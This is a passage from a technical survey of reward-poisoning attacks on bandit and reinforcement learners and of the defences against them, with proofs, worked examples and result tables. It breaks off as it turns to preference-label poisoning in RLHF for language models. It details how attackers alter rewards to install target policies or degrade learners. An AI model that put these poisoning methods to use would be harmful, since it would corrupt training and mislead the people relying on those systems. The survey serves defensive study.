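The weak point is the third constraint, since the vectors in step 4 could be too long. To keep them short, the researchers replace the constant penalty of the original LSVI-UCB with one that grows as √t, which they say keeps the learner's weight vectors shorter than 1/(2S) for S states. This bound does not hold in general, because the data grow in proportion to t and outweigh the penalty. With one state, one feature, one step and a constant reward of 1, the weight after 99 episodes is 99/(99 + 40) = 0.71, above the limit of 0.5. The argument is stronger when no reward vectors of any length give a non-negative margin under the first two constraints.

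The paper gives only a short sketch for a margin of exactly zero. The altered learner's regret guarantee is also weaker, of order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

Even a complete proof would show only that this learner resists poisoning. As with linear bandits, a learner that ignored the features could still be vulnerable on the same task.

### The threshold for Q-learning

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover the threshold B₃ of Zhang and colleagues, above which a fixed change to the rewards can teach a Q-learner the target policy. They give each pair of state and action its own feature and replace the third constraint with a cap of B on each change. The margin is then

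ε = 2(B − B₃)/(1 + γ),

which is positive exactly when B exceeds B₃. The formula follows from Zhang and colleagues' construction. On the five-state chain with B = 0.2, it gives a margin of 0.072, which is the target's lead in their poisoned table.

The match is loose. The construction breaks the second constraint by raising the reward for hitting the wall, which is a target action. An attacker who left that reward at −0.1 would have to lower the reward for moving right by about 1.39, because hitting the wall forever is worth −1 and moving right is worth 0.385. The second constraint matters when the attack cost is total change, but Zhang and colleagues count the rounds when the agent is off target. The formula also understates the best margin, since a fixed change can succeed on the chain with a cap of about 0.103, which is below B₃.

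### The same attack without knowledge of the environment

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also attack a single learner in an unknown linear Markov decision process. The attacker knows the features but not the rewards or transitions.

For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker replaces the rewards with false ones that make the target policy look best. It finds a direction in feature space that favours the target's actions, and estimates only how much each action contributes to the value of the next state. Once the learner follows the target, the attacker uses the true rewards along the target's path to estimate the target's Q-values. It then restores the target's rewards, apart from a temporary correction for the earlier false ones, and penalises all other actions.

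The total change is at most of order

H·T₁ + d^(3/2)·H^(5/2)·S · ( √(T·T₁) + T/√T₁ ),

ignoring logarithms. A longer first stage adds false data that the learner has to overcome, while a shorter one leaves the estimates less precise. The two effects balance at T₁ = √T, which gives a cost of order T^(3/4). With ten features and ten steps per episode, the factors in front come to 10,000·S, so the bound falls below the total number of rewards only after about 10¹²·S⁴ episodes.

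The proof requires that the learner be an optimistic algorithm that builds a model of the environment, and that no action lead outside a known set of states. It also assumes, without proof, a bound on the learner's regret in the second stage, after the learner has absorbed the false data from the first. If either stage fails its check, the attack algorithm reports that the target is not attackable, but this means only that this particular attack has no guarantee.

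### Tests on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. They applied it to four standard tasks: making a simulated two-legged robot run forwards (Half-Cheetah), swinging a car up a hill (MountainCar), balancing a pole upright (Pendulum), and reaching a goal in the corner of a grid (FrozenLake). They obtained most of the target policies by training on altered rewards.

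CTRL's results vary from run to run, so the researchers repeated it until they had 100 representations of each task with a positive best margin and 100 without. They then attacked a learner on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes, with an attacker that knew the representation. They checked whether the total change fell below a straight line fitted to the first 500 episodes, and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the percentage of representations that met each criterion.

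| Task and target behaviour | Positive margin: cost slowed | Positive margin: behaviour learned | No positive margin: cost slowed | No positive margin: behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah: run backwards | 100% | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| MountainCar: climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 8% | 12% |
| Pendulum: hold at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 5% | 7% |
| FrozenLake: miss the goal | 100% | 98% | 0% | 7% |

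The sign of the margin predicted the outcome well, but the criteria for success were lenient. An attack cost that slowed after 500 episodes and then grew at a steady rate would count as a success, although such a cost is linear in T. The robot met its criterion if its average speed was negative. The researchers also measured how close the learner came to the target policy by comparing the weights of their neural networks, although networks with different weights can behave alike.

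In a separate test, they generated artificial linear tasks with 20 states, five actions, ten features and ten steps, then added noise to the reward vectors and solved the program again. When the best margin was more than 0.1 from zero, its sign stayed the same in at least 98% of tasks at every noise level. When the margin was closer to zero, the sign stayed the same in 94% of tasks with noise of 0.05 and in 60% with noise of 0.2. Noise in the transitions never changed the sign, but even small amounts of noise in the features often did. This matters for learned representations because CTRL has to estimate the features.

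The test classified each of the four tasks as attackable in some representations and robust in others. Robustness therefore depends on both the task and the features used to represent it, so a designer cannot conclude that a robot's task is safe because one representation of it resists attack. Although the researchers are cautious about the original environments, they conclude that the test accurately predicts attack success there.

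The definition of success is also strict, since the target policy's action has to be the best in every state the policy can reach. An attacker who wants the robot to run backwards would hardly mind if it placed a foot differently in a few rare positions. The program can be extended to a set of acceptable actions in each state, but only if all the resulting policies visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately. A negative result for one exact policy therefore does not rule out that the attacker could teach another, equally damaging policy with little poisoning.

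## Proofs and tests of defences

Liu and Shroff prove that an attacker can steer any learner that has logarithmic regret, while Lykouris and colleagues construct a learner whose regret stays small when someone falsifies rewards. Both theorems can hold for the same learner because only Liu and Shroff's attacker sees the pulled arm before choosing the false reward.

### Defences that rely on chance

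Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, an algorithm related to UCB. The learner pulls the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward falls further below another's than chance could explain. An attacker who falsifies about log T early rewards can get the best arm dropped.

Their remedy is to run several copies of the learner, called layers, at different speeds and to pick one at random in each round. If an attacker changes rewards by a total of C, a slow layer picked with probability 1/C receives only about 1 of that change on average. The fast layers reach a first answer quickly. When a slow layer drops an arm, every faster layer must drop it too, so a misled fast layer eventually stops playing the wrong arm.

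The learner does not need to know C. Write d_a for the amount by which arm a's mean falls short of the best arm's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ_a [ K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T ] / d_a · log(KT/δ).

Without an attack, this bound exceeds UCB's by a factor of about log T, which is 14 over a million rounds. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the regret that corruption adds to a term of order KC, which no longer grows as the arms' mean rewards get closer together.

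Neither guarantee covers an attacker who sees the pulled arm. The layered learner has regret of order (log T)² on genuine rewards, so the oracle attack can steer it with a total change of that order. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues tested this learner against the attack of Jun and colleagues, using ten arms and 200,000 rounds. The learner did well without an attack, did poorly when the attack budget was 6,000, and failed when it was 9,000.

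### The price that no learner can avoid

An attacker needs a larger budget to steer a learner that samples every arm more often, but such a learner has higher regret when nobody attacks, and some attacker can always make its regret linear with a budget of the same order as this ordinary regret. Wang and colleagues use this fact to limit what any defence can guarantee. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every budget C. A budget of order T^α can force regret of order T, so C^β must be at least of order T at that budget, which means that β ≥ 1/α. If the learner's ordinary regret is of order √T, the second term of its guarantee can therefore be no better than C². If its ordinary regret grows only as a power of log T, no fixed power of C is possible.

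A second limit holds even if the learner knows the attack budget C. With K arms and more than KC rounds, for any algorithm there is an attack within that budget that causes regret of order KC. Bogunovic and colleagues first proved this for linear bandits.

A simple case shows where the factor K comes from. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the attacker replaces each 1 with 0 until the budget C runs out. The learner then sees only zeros and cannot tell which arm is good. In the first KC rounds it must pull some arm at most C times. If that is the good arm, the attacker can replace all of its rewards, and the learner loses 1 in at least KC − C rounds. With ten arms and a budget of 1,000, the loss is at least 9,000. An attacker who had to act before the learner chose an arm would have to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, and would run out of budget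 after 1,000 rounds.

Low regret also limits how often an attacker can steer the learner to a target arm. If the target's mean reward is d below the best arm's, a learner with regret R pulls the target at most R/d times.

### Preparing for a known budget

An attacker with a total budget of C can move an average of N rewards by at most C/N. SE-WR, the learner that Wang and colleagues use when they know C, adds this amount to the usual confidence width:

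√( log(2/δ) / N ) + C/N.

It pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm once its widened interval lies below that of the best arm. An arm that trails by d survives for about log T/d² + C/d pulls. Since each of these loses d, the arm costs about log T/d + C in regret. Over all arms the regret is of order

Σ_a log T / d_a + KC,

which matches the limit above apart from constant factors. Lykouris and colleagues had proposed the same widening, but their analysis gave C/d for each arm instead of C.

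This protection increases the learner's regret even if nobody attacks. Suppose the news site prepares for a total change of 1,000. The widened intervals for A and B cannot separate until 2 × 1,000/N is less than the gap of 0.06, so the site shows B more than 33,000 times and loses about 2,000 clicks. If an attacker changes the rewards by more than the site prepared for, the guarantee no longer holds and the regret can grow in proportion to T.

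The same idea protects a bandit whose actions an attacker alters. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) steer UCB towards a target arm by replacing each non-target arm it chooses with the arm that looks worst. This is the bandit version of their attack on reinforcement learning, and the number of replacements grows as log T.

If the target is the worst arm, Liu and Lai prove that no attack with a logarithmic number of replacements can keep the pulls of other arms below order T^α, for any α below 9/(64K). This bound is weak in practice, since T^α is at most about 1.3 with ten arms and ten million rounds.

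The MOUCB defence assumes that the learner knows an upper limit A on the number of actions the attacker alters. These alterations can shift the average reward of an arm pulled N times by at most A/N times the difference between the mean rewards of the best and worst arms. The learner first pulls every arm 2A times to bound this difference from the data, then follows the UCB rule with an extra bonus for the largest shift the attacker could have caused. Its regret over T rounds is at most of order max(log T, A).

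In a simulation with ten arms and ten million rounds, Liu and Lai set A to 3,000 and let the attacker alter 2,000 actions. MOUCB pulled the best arm almost as often as UCB did without an attack. But MOUCB starts by pulling all arms equally for 60,000 rounds, which loses about 27,000 in reward because the arms' means ran from 0.1 to 1.0. Afterwards the extra bonus is about 5,400/N, so the learner keeps returning to an arm whose mean is d below the best until it has pulled that arm about 5,400/d times. The total loss is therefore about 50,000, even if nobody attacks. UCB without an attack would lose only about 40 over the whole run if the noise was 0.1, as in the paper's first simulation. This difference is hard to see in a plot of how often each learner pulls the best arm, because MOUCB pulls other arms in less than 2% of rounds.

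### Preparing for an unknown budget

A learner that does not know C could assume a budget of √(T/K) and run SE-WR. Its regret is then of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms, if the attacker stays within that budget, but may be linear otherwise. Wang and colleagues construct two learners whose regret increases more gradually as C grows.

PE-WR works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It allows for a large attack budget at first, and once this allowance falls below √(T/K), it halves the allowance each phase. In a late phase the attacker may be able to make it drop the best arm, but by then only arms close to the best remain, so the loss is small.

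The other learner, MS-SE-WR, runs about log₂ T copies of a variant of SE-WR, each prepared for a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on). A second bandit algorithm, either EXP3.P or CORRAL, treats the copies as arms and learns which gives the most reward. The table compares the guarantees, and its last column gives the budget at which each bound reaches T for ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

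| Learner | Knows C? | Regret | Budget at which the bound reaches T |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR | Yes | Σ_a 1/d_a + KC | 100,000 |
| PE-WR | No | √(KT) + KC² | 316 |
| MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P | No | √(KC) · T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | No | KC√T | 100 |

Protection is therefore far weaker when the budget is unknown, but these figures are still well above the total change of about 16 that Zuo used to steer UCB over a million rounds.

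Wang and colleagues tested the learners on ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and means from 0.45 to 0.9, over 200,000 rounds. When the learners were given the budget, SE-WR and its variants kept their regret sublinear, while UCB and the fast-slow learner of Lykouris and colleagues did badly. When the learners were not given the budget, only MS-SE-WR had sublinear regret at a budget of 9,000.

The theorems do not explain that last result. At this budget KC is 90,000, which is what a learner would lose by pulling the worst arm in every round, and the bounds for MS-SE-WR are even larger. The researchers used only the attack of Jun and colleagues, which was designed to steer ordinary UCB, and an attack designed for MS-SE-WR might have done more damage.

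### Exploring for ever

Zuo asks what a learner can achieve against any attacker who sees its choices and has a budget of o(T), including budgets too large for the learners in the table. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Sublinear regret is impossible in this setting, so Zuo's weaker goal is to earn at least a share 1 − ε of what the best arm would earn, minus o(T). No learner can guarantee a share of 1, because for each learner there is some ε > 0 and some attack with an o(T) budget that holds its share to 1 − ε or less.

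Zuo's simpler defence, the smoothed response, pulls each other arm with constant probability ρ = ε/K and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward. The number of genuine rewards from every arm grows in proportion to T, so an attacker with an o(T) budget cannot make the best arm look inferior indefinitely.

On the news site, with ε = 0.1, each article that looks inferior still appears in 5% of rounds. An attacker who wants to keep A's average at or below B's must remove an average of 0.06 clicks per display of A, or 0.003 per round. At that rate, a budget of 1,000 altered clicks lasts about 333,000 rounds, and steering the site for a million rounds takes about 3,000.

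Without an attack, the site shows B in 5% of rounds and loses 0.06 of a click each time. The average loss is also 0.003 of a click per round, or 3,000 clicks in a million rounds, compared with about 430 for UCB. In this two-arm case, the learner loses exactly as much reward to the extra exploration without an attack as the attacker must change to overcome it.

The second defence, the quantal response, divides each arm's average by the highest average and chooses the arm with probability proportional to exp(λ × ratio), where λ = 2 log(K/ε). It explores arms less often when they look much worse. With genuine averages, it shows B in about 2.7% of rounds and loses about 1,600 clicks in a million.

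The attacker can exploit this by turning every click on A into a non-click, which keeps A's ratio at 0. The site then shows A in only one round in 401, so hiding A for a million rounds takes about 250 altered clicks instead of 3,000. The number of altered clicks still grows in proportion to T, as the theorem requires, but at a much lower rate.

In Zuo's simulations, two arms had means of 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker could turn 1,000 of the better arm's rewards from 1 to 0 over 100,000 rounds. More exploration helped both defences find the better arm sooner, but it reduced their rewards later.

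### Checking some of the rewards

A learner that can verify rewards does not need to explore forever. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi et al., 2022) studies a learner that can check the true reward from a limited number of pulls. A news site, for example, might compare a recorded click with a second log that the attacker cannot access.

In the simplest scheme, the learner verifies every reward in an initial exploration stage and then commits to the arm with the highest verified average, so an attacker cannot affect the choice. With about log T checks, multiplied by a factor that depends on the gaps, the learner achieves logarithmic regret again, however much the attacker changes the rewards. Rangi and colleagues also prove that any learner needs on the order of log T checks to recover this regret. As a rough estimate for the news site,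 log T/0.06² is about 3,800 checks per article over a million rounds.

If the learner can make only V checks, their method has regret of order min(C, T/√V), which limits the damage even when C is very large. With 10,000 checks and a million rounds, the second term is 10,000. This guarantee holds only against an attacker who must act before the learner chooses an arm. As Wang and colleagues point out, verification is an additional assumption about the learner, so these results do not contradict the KC limit.

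### Testing whether an arm's rewards stay consistent

The overlap test that Wang, Wang and Wang add to UCB and ε-greedy does not need a second source of rewards. When there is no attack, the test barely affects the learner's performance, because false alarms are rare and the learner otherwise behaves as usual.

Their main finding is that the known attacks usually trigger the alarm, and that an undetected attack on these learners succeeds only if the first recorded reward is low enough. Suppose this reward exceeds the target's true mean by β(1) + x, where β(1) is the confidence width after one pull and x > 0. Then an undetected attacker who changes the rewards by a total of C can make UCB pull the target at most about 3C/x times, plus a number that grows as log T.

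In the two-arm example with noise of 0.1, x is about 0.69 if the learner tries the better arm first. To keep UCB on the target arm for a million rounds without triggering an alarm, an attacker would then have to change the rewards by a total of at least 230,000. An attacker who did not care about detection would need a total change of about 2.

In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability. It raised no alarm during the researchers' own stealthy attack, which limits how far it lowers each average.

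The test gives much less protection to a site that uses clicks as rewards. With σ = ½, two arms and a 5% chance of a false alarm, β(1) is about 1.56. A click reward cannot exceed the target's mean by more than 1, so the condition that rules out stealthy attacks never holds.

The researchers mention that the learner could restart its estimates after an alarm, but they do not study this. Restarting automatically would create a new weakness, because an attacker could trigger the alarm to make the learner explore again.

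### Inferring the original rewards in reinforcement learning

In Markov decision processes, BARBAR-RL has a regret bound of the same form as PE-WR's, and large gaps between good and bad actions also give some protection. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers a learner that must choose a policy using a set of rewards that has already been poisoned.

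The learner knows the transition probabilities and the poisoned rewards R̂, but not the genuine rewards R. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, that lets the target policy beat every other policy by a margin m. It then solves

maximise over policies π the smallest value of score(π, R), over all R for which R̂ is the smallest successful attack.

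This looks difficult because the inner problem contains the attacker's own optimisation, but it simplifies as follows.

1. The best policy under R̂ must be the attacker's target.
2. An attacker who changes as little as possible leaves a rival policy exactly m behind if that rival limited the attack. A neighbour of the target that trails by more than m had no influence on it.
3. Let v(π) be the list of the shares of time that policy π spends on each pair of state and action, so that its score is the sum of v(π) × R over all pairs. The geometry of the smallest change then requires that R = R̂ + Σ_j α_j · (v_j − v_target), where j runs over the neighbours exactly m behind and each α_j is zero or positive.
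4. The learner cannot tell how large the α_j are. It therefore accepts only policies whose score does not fall when any α_j grows, which means that v(π) · (v_j − v_target) ≥ 0 for every j.
5. Among these, it picks the policy with the highest score under R̂. Both the condition and the score are linear in v(π), so this is a linear program.

The policy's score under the true rewards is then at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues also bound how far the policy can fall short of the best policy, compared with how far the attacker's target policy falls short.

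Suppose a news site with three articles sees average rewards of 0.6 for B, 0.5 for A and 0.2 for C, and that m is 0.1. Since A trails B by exactly m, the attacker may have raised B and lowered A by the same unknown amount. To guard against this, the learner must show A at least as often as B, and the best way to do so is to show each half the time. It then earns an average of 0.55 per round however large the changes were, because they cancel. If the genuine rewards were 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, always showing B would earn only 0.3. If nobody tampered with the rewards, the defence earns 0.05 less per round than always showing B.

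The defence depends on the learner's guess about m. If the site assumes that m is at most 0.05, it concludes that A trails by too much for an attack to have happened and shows only B, which leaves it unprotected. If it allows for any margin up to 0.2, it still treats A as the suspicious rival and reaches the same half-and-half policy. Guessing too high is therefore safer, but the site will also hedge when the best article has a small, genuine lead.

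An attacker can also defeat the inference by changing rewards more than necessary. If the genuine rewards for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker might leave B alone, as an online attacker usually would, and lower A to 0.1. C is then the rival that trails B by exactly 0.1, so the learner splits its displays between B and C. It earns 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would have earned by displaying only B, as the attacker wants. Sampling noise causes a similar problem, because a learner that estimates rewards from data will rarely find a rival that trails by exactly the margin.

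### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nika, Singla and Radanovic address the problem of guessing the margin in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (2023). They model defence as a game over T rounds in which the attacker can change its strategy in response to the defender. In each round, the defender chooses a value for the defence's parameter and sees how well it worked.

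The first algorithm, Exp3-DARP, treats the candidate values as the arms of a bandit and uses Exp3 to choose among them. Its regret against a defender that uses the best fixed value throughout is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate if rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. In a stochastic environment, a second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, performs better when the attacker's strategy changes more smoothly. Defences that ignore the structure of the attack have linear regret against an attacker who learns how they behave.

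These guarantees are relative to the best fixed setting of the same defence, not to a learner that sees genuine rewards. If every setting performs poorly against a particular attacker, Exp3-DARP can also perform poorly and still meet its bound.

McMahan and colleagues, in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, model defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy knowing that the attacker will then choose the most damaging response. The attacker may falsify states, observations, actions or rewards as the policy runs. The defender sees only what the attacker lets through, so the game has hidden information, and finding the best defence is NP-hard in general. In many cases, however, the defender can compute the best policy among those that depend only on the current observation in polynomial time.

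Such a policy has a guarantee against every attack the game allows, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the policy, but it may earn less than an ordinary policy when nobody attacks. It also addresses a different danger than the bandit defences above do. The defender plans the policy before deployment and does not learn from the rewards it receives afterwards, so false rewards matter only if the policy bases its actions on them.

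## Experiments on neural-network learners

The proofs so far cover learners that keep an average for each arm, a value for each action in each state, or a linear formula over known features. None of these suits a walking robot, whose joints can take infinitely many positions. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network to turn a description of the state into values or actions. These learners generally have no regret guarantee, and each update changes the network's output in many states at once, including states whose rewards the attacker never altered, so the proofs do not extend to them. Researchers therefore train networks under attack and measure the results.

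These experiments mostly use simulated tasks. In the simpler ones, the learner balances a pole (CartPole), swings up a jointed arm (Acrobot), lands a spacecraft (LunarLander) or drives a car (MountainCar). In the harder ones, it controls the joints of a robot, such as HalfCheetah or the one-legged Hopper.

### A false task that stays the same

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Yinglun Xu, Qi Zeng and Gagandeep Singh, extends the idea behind the oracle attack on bandits to neural networks, so the learner again faces a fixed task with false rewards. The attacker knows neither the task nor the algorithm and cannot rely on a regret guarantee. Xu, Zeng and Singh instead assume that a good learner finds a near-optimal policy in any fixed task and takes near-optimal actions on most steps.

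Changing rewards at random moments achieves little. If every episode has the same length, a fixed change at random steps shifts the average total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The researchers therefore propose two rules that depend on the action, both of which start from a policy the attacker generates at random.

The first attack lowers the reward whenever the learner's action is close to the random policy's, so the learner comes to avoid one action in each state. In a maze with a single correct turn at each junction, avoiding the correct turn once is enough to miss the exit. The second attack lowers the reward whenever the learner's action is far from the random policy's, so the learner imitates that policy. This works better in an open space, where a learner can get around one forbidden move but a random walk rarely reaches the exit. Neither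 attack has to change many rewards once the learner behaves as the attacker intends.

The researchers tested two versions of deep Q-learning on the four simpler tasks and four other algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on four robots. They limited the share of steps the attacker could change, the change per step, and the total change per episode. They scored each run by the best policy the learner had at any point in training. This is a demanding test of an attack, because a single good policy, even early in training, means the attack failed.

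The table shows Hopper scores, averaged over ten runs, for different shares of changed steps. Without an attack, a good policy scores about 3,500.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random changes | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, avoid the random policy | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, imitate the random policy | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
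| TD3, random changes | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, avoid the random policy | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, imitate the random policy | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

The avoidance attack ruined both learners' performance by changing the rewards at 2% of steps, while random changes of the same size had little effect. The imitation attack was less reliable, and the learner sometimes performed better when the attack budget was larger.

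Although these shares are small, the changes to the rewards were large. On Hopper the cap was 25 per step, although even the best policy earns only about 4 per step. Changing 2% of 600,000 steps allows a total change of up to 300,000, and a simple range check would probably catch such changes. The researchers also say that they kept each per-episode limit below the difference between the best and worst episode totals, but the limits they used exceed that difference for MountainCar (a limit of 200 against a difference of 100) and Acrobot (500 against 400).

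Two experiments test the reasoning behind the attacks. The theorem predicts that a penalty has little effect until it is large enough to change the best policy, and that increasing it further adds nothing. Scores on the simpler tasks followed this pattern. On MountainCar, the learners also stopped taking penalised actions after the first few rounds of training, which explains why the attacker needs to change so few steps. The Hopper scores show only that damage is possible, since the theory does not predict what share of steps the attacker must change before a learner collapses. The attacks failed in a few cases, such as against one of the Q-learners on LunarLander, perhaps because that learner does not meet the assumption.

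### Attacking the most vulnerable updates

An attacker who can follow the learner's progress may do more with a smaller budget. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) studies learners such as PPO that collect a batch of experience, use it to update the policy, and then discard it. The attacker sees each batch before the learner does but can poison only a limited number of batches, each by a limited amount.

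The attacker decides when to attack by estimating how sensitive each update is. Sun and colleagues define an update's stability radius as the smallest change to the batch that shifts the resulting policy by more than a set amount. In practice, the attacker keeps an imitation of the learner and computes the next policy with and without the poison. It attacks if the difference between the two ranks high among those it has seen so far. For example, an attacker that can poison 30 of the remaining 100 updates would attack if the difference was in the top 30%.

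To decide what to change, the attacker trains its own network on the genuine experience to estimate the long-term value of each state. Without these estimates, the attacker could easily help the learner by mistake, for instance by steering it towards an action that has a low immediate reward but leads to a state with a very high value.

The study tested four algorithms on CartPole, LunarLander and three robots, with ten runs of each combination. In almost all cases, the attack lowered rewards more than the same attack with random timing. Both did more damage than random poisoning, which sometimes helped the learner. An attacker who knew the learner's algorithm but not its network's weights still did damage, though less.

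The comparison with random timing supports the idea that some updates are more vulnerable than others, but it does not test a threshold or a rate from the proofs. Xu, Zeng and Singh also object that the method needs more computation than the learner itself, and that it cannot work on a learner that updates after every step, because the attacker has to see a whole batch first.

### Installing a chosen policy

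Installing a bad policy lowers a learner's performance, but an attack can lower performance without controlling which policy the learner adopts. A Hopper agent that scores 55, for example, could be falling over in many different ways, and any of them would satisfy an attacker who only wants a low score. Xu, Zeng and Singh list the inability to induce a target policy as a limitation of their attacks.

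Sun and colleagues argue that the order of difficulty reverses when the attacker does not know the task. Pushing the reward as low as possible is then harder than teaching a target policy, because the attacker must first find out what the worst behaviour is. An attacker who only wants a poor result can skip that step, since a randomly generated policy is usually bad enough to serve as the target.

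Their own test of a chosen policy used the simplest kind of target, always going right in CartPole and LunarLander. The attack led the learners to take that action most of the time, whereas an older method, which nudges the observed state until the target action becomes the most likely one, mostly failed. The older method suits a learner that always takes its top choice, but a learner that chooses at random with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 will still take the other action almost half the time.

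More varied targets appear in Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker knows neither the task nor the algorithm and lowers each reward by

Δ · d(a, target(s)),

where d is the distance between the learner's action and the target's, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the largest penalty. If the actions form a short list, as in MountainCar, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. On a robot, the penalty shrinks steadily as the action approaches the target, which gives the learner a direction to follow. Xu and Singh call the attack adaptive, but it ignores the learner's internal state and is therefore non-adaptive in the sense used for attacks on Q-learning.

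Suppose that a learner's actions lie an average distance of at most δ from the best ones in any fixed task, except with probability p. The total change to the rewards is then at most (δ + p)·T·Δ, provided the penalty Δ is large enough to make the target policy the best. In MountainCar, with 240,000 steps, Δ = 3, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the bound is 43,200. As in bandits, also raising the rewards of target actions requires a larger total change, here 720,000, because the attacker has to change the reward at every step. The bound still grows in proportion to T because the assumption allows the learner to keep exploring at a constant rate.

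The researchers trained a deep Q-learner on MountainCar and TD3 on HalfCheetah, ten times per setting. The target policies were random, of medium quality, or as good as a policy the learner could find on its own. The results match several predictions from the proofs for small environments.

- If the penalty was too small, the learner behaved almost as it would without an attack, which is the pattern that Zhang and colleagues' thresholds for Q-learning would suggest.
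- A larger penalty did not always increase the total change, because the learner strayed from the target less often.
- Given the same total budget, the attack brought the learner closer to the target than one that also rewarded target actions. That alternative spent its budget early, and genuine rewards then undid its effect.

When the distance-based attack ran out of budget, the learner mostly stayed with the target actions because it seldom tried the others. Xu and Singh measured the average distance between the learner's actions and the target's during training. This average can be small even if the learner acts differently from the target in a few critical states. The tests by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues on learned representations have a similar weakness.

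Much of this work uses algorithms from before 2020. More recently, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies a deep Q-learner that controls a wireless network with panels that redirect radio signals. The attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, and aims to lower the learner's performance. Whenever the learner's recent rewards have been high, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor would leave the best policy unchanged, so scaling misleads the learner only because the attacker applies it selectively. Because the false rewards depend on how well the learner is doing, the assumption of a fixed task no longer holds.

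### Stored datasets and cautious learners

Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker who can set the rewards in a stored dataset to any values can teach any policy to a learner that treats its estimates as exact. Neural networks trained on stored data behave differently because they may greatly overestimate the value of an action they have never seen in some state, and the learner cannot try the action to correct the error. Modern offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they stay close to the actions in the data.

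Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) explain in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism also protects against false rewards. An online attacker can steer a learner away from good actions so that it never sees their results, but an offline learner always has the expert's actions in its dataset, whatever rewards are attached to them.

Their attack makes the good policies in the data look bad and the bad ones look good. The attacker has the whole dataset but doesn't know the learner's algorithm. It trains on the data with all rewards reversed to find a bad policy, and trains repeatedly to find several good ones. It then raises the rewards of actions close to the bad policy's and lowers the rewards of actions close to the good policies'. The total change equals the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30% of the rewards, and no single change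 exceeds twice the largest reward in the data.

Xu and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of stored robot data, using three pessimistic algorithms (TD3+BC, IQL and CQL). Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Medium" data come from a policy of middling quality, "medium-expert" data add data from an expert, and "medium-replay" data were collected while the medium policy was being trained.

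| Data and learner | No attack | 30% reversed at random | Their attack | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
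| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The total score over the six rows falls from 488 to 414 with random reversals and to 331 under the attack. Most of the loss from random reversals comes from the last row. Without that row, random reversals lower the total by 3% and the attack lowers it by 25%. The fourth row shows how strong the effect of pessimism can be. A single medium policy produced all the data in that row, so the learner had little else to copy and kept 83% of its score even with every reward reversed.

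Earlier tests of robust offline algorithms relied on random reversals, and these results suggest that those tests were too easy. An older online attack, adapted to stored data, cut the score in the third row to 1.7, compared with 37.8 under the new attack, so the new attack is not the worst case either. In a separate test on the same Hopper data, the new attack harmed all four algorithms, but AWAC held up much better than the rest.

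### How a flipped label changes a language model

Language models also learn from rewards, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then trains to score well. An attacker who marks the wrong answer as better therefore poisons the reward indirectly. Some language models also train on rewards that a program computes, such as whether code passes its tests. An attacker would then have to tamper with the program or the tests, which the studies below do not cover.

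The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

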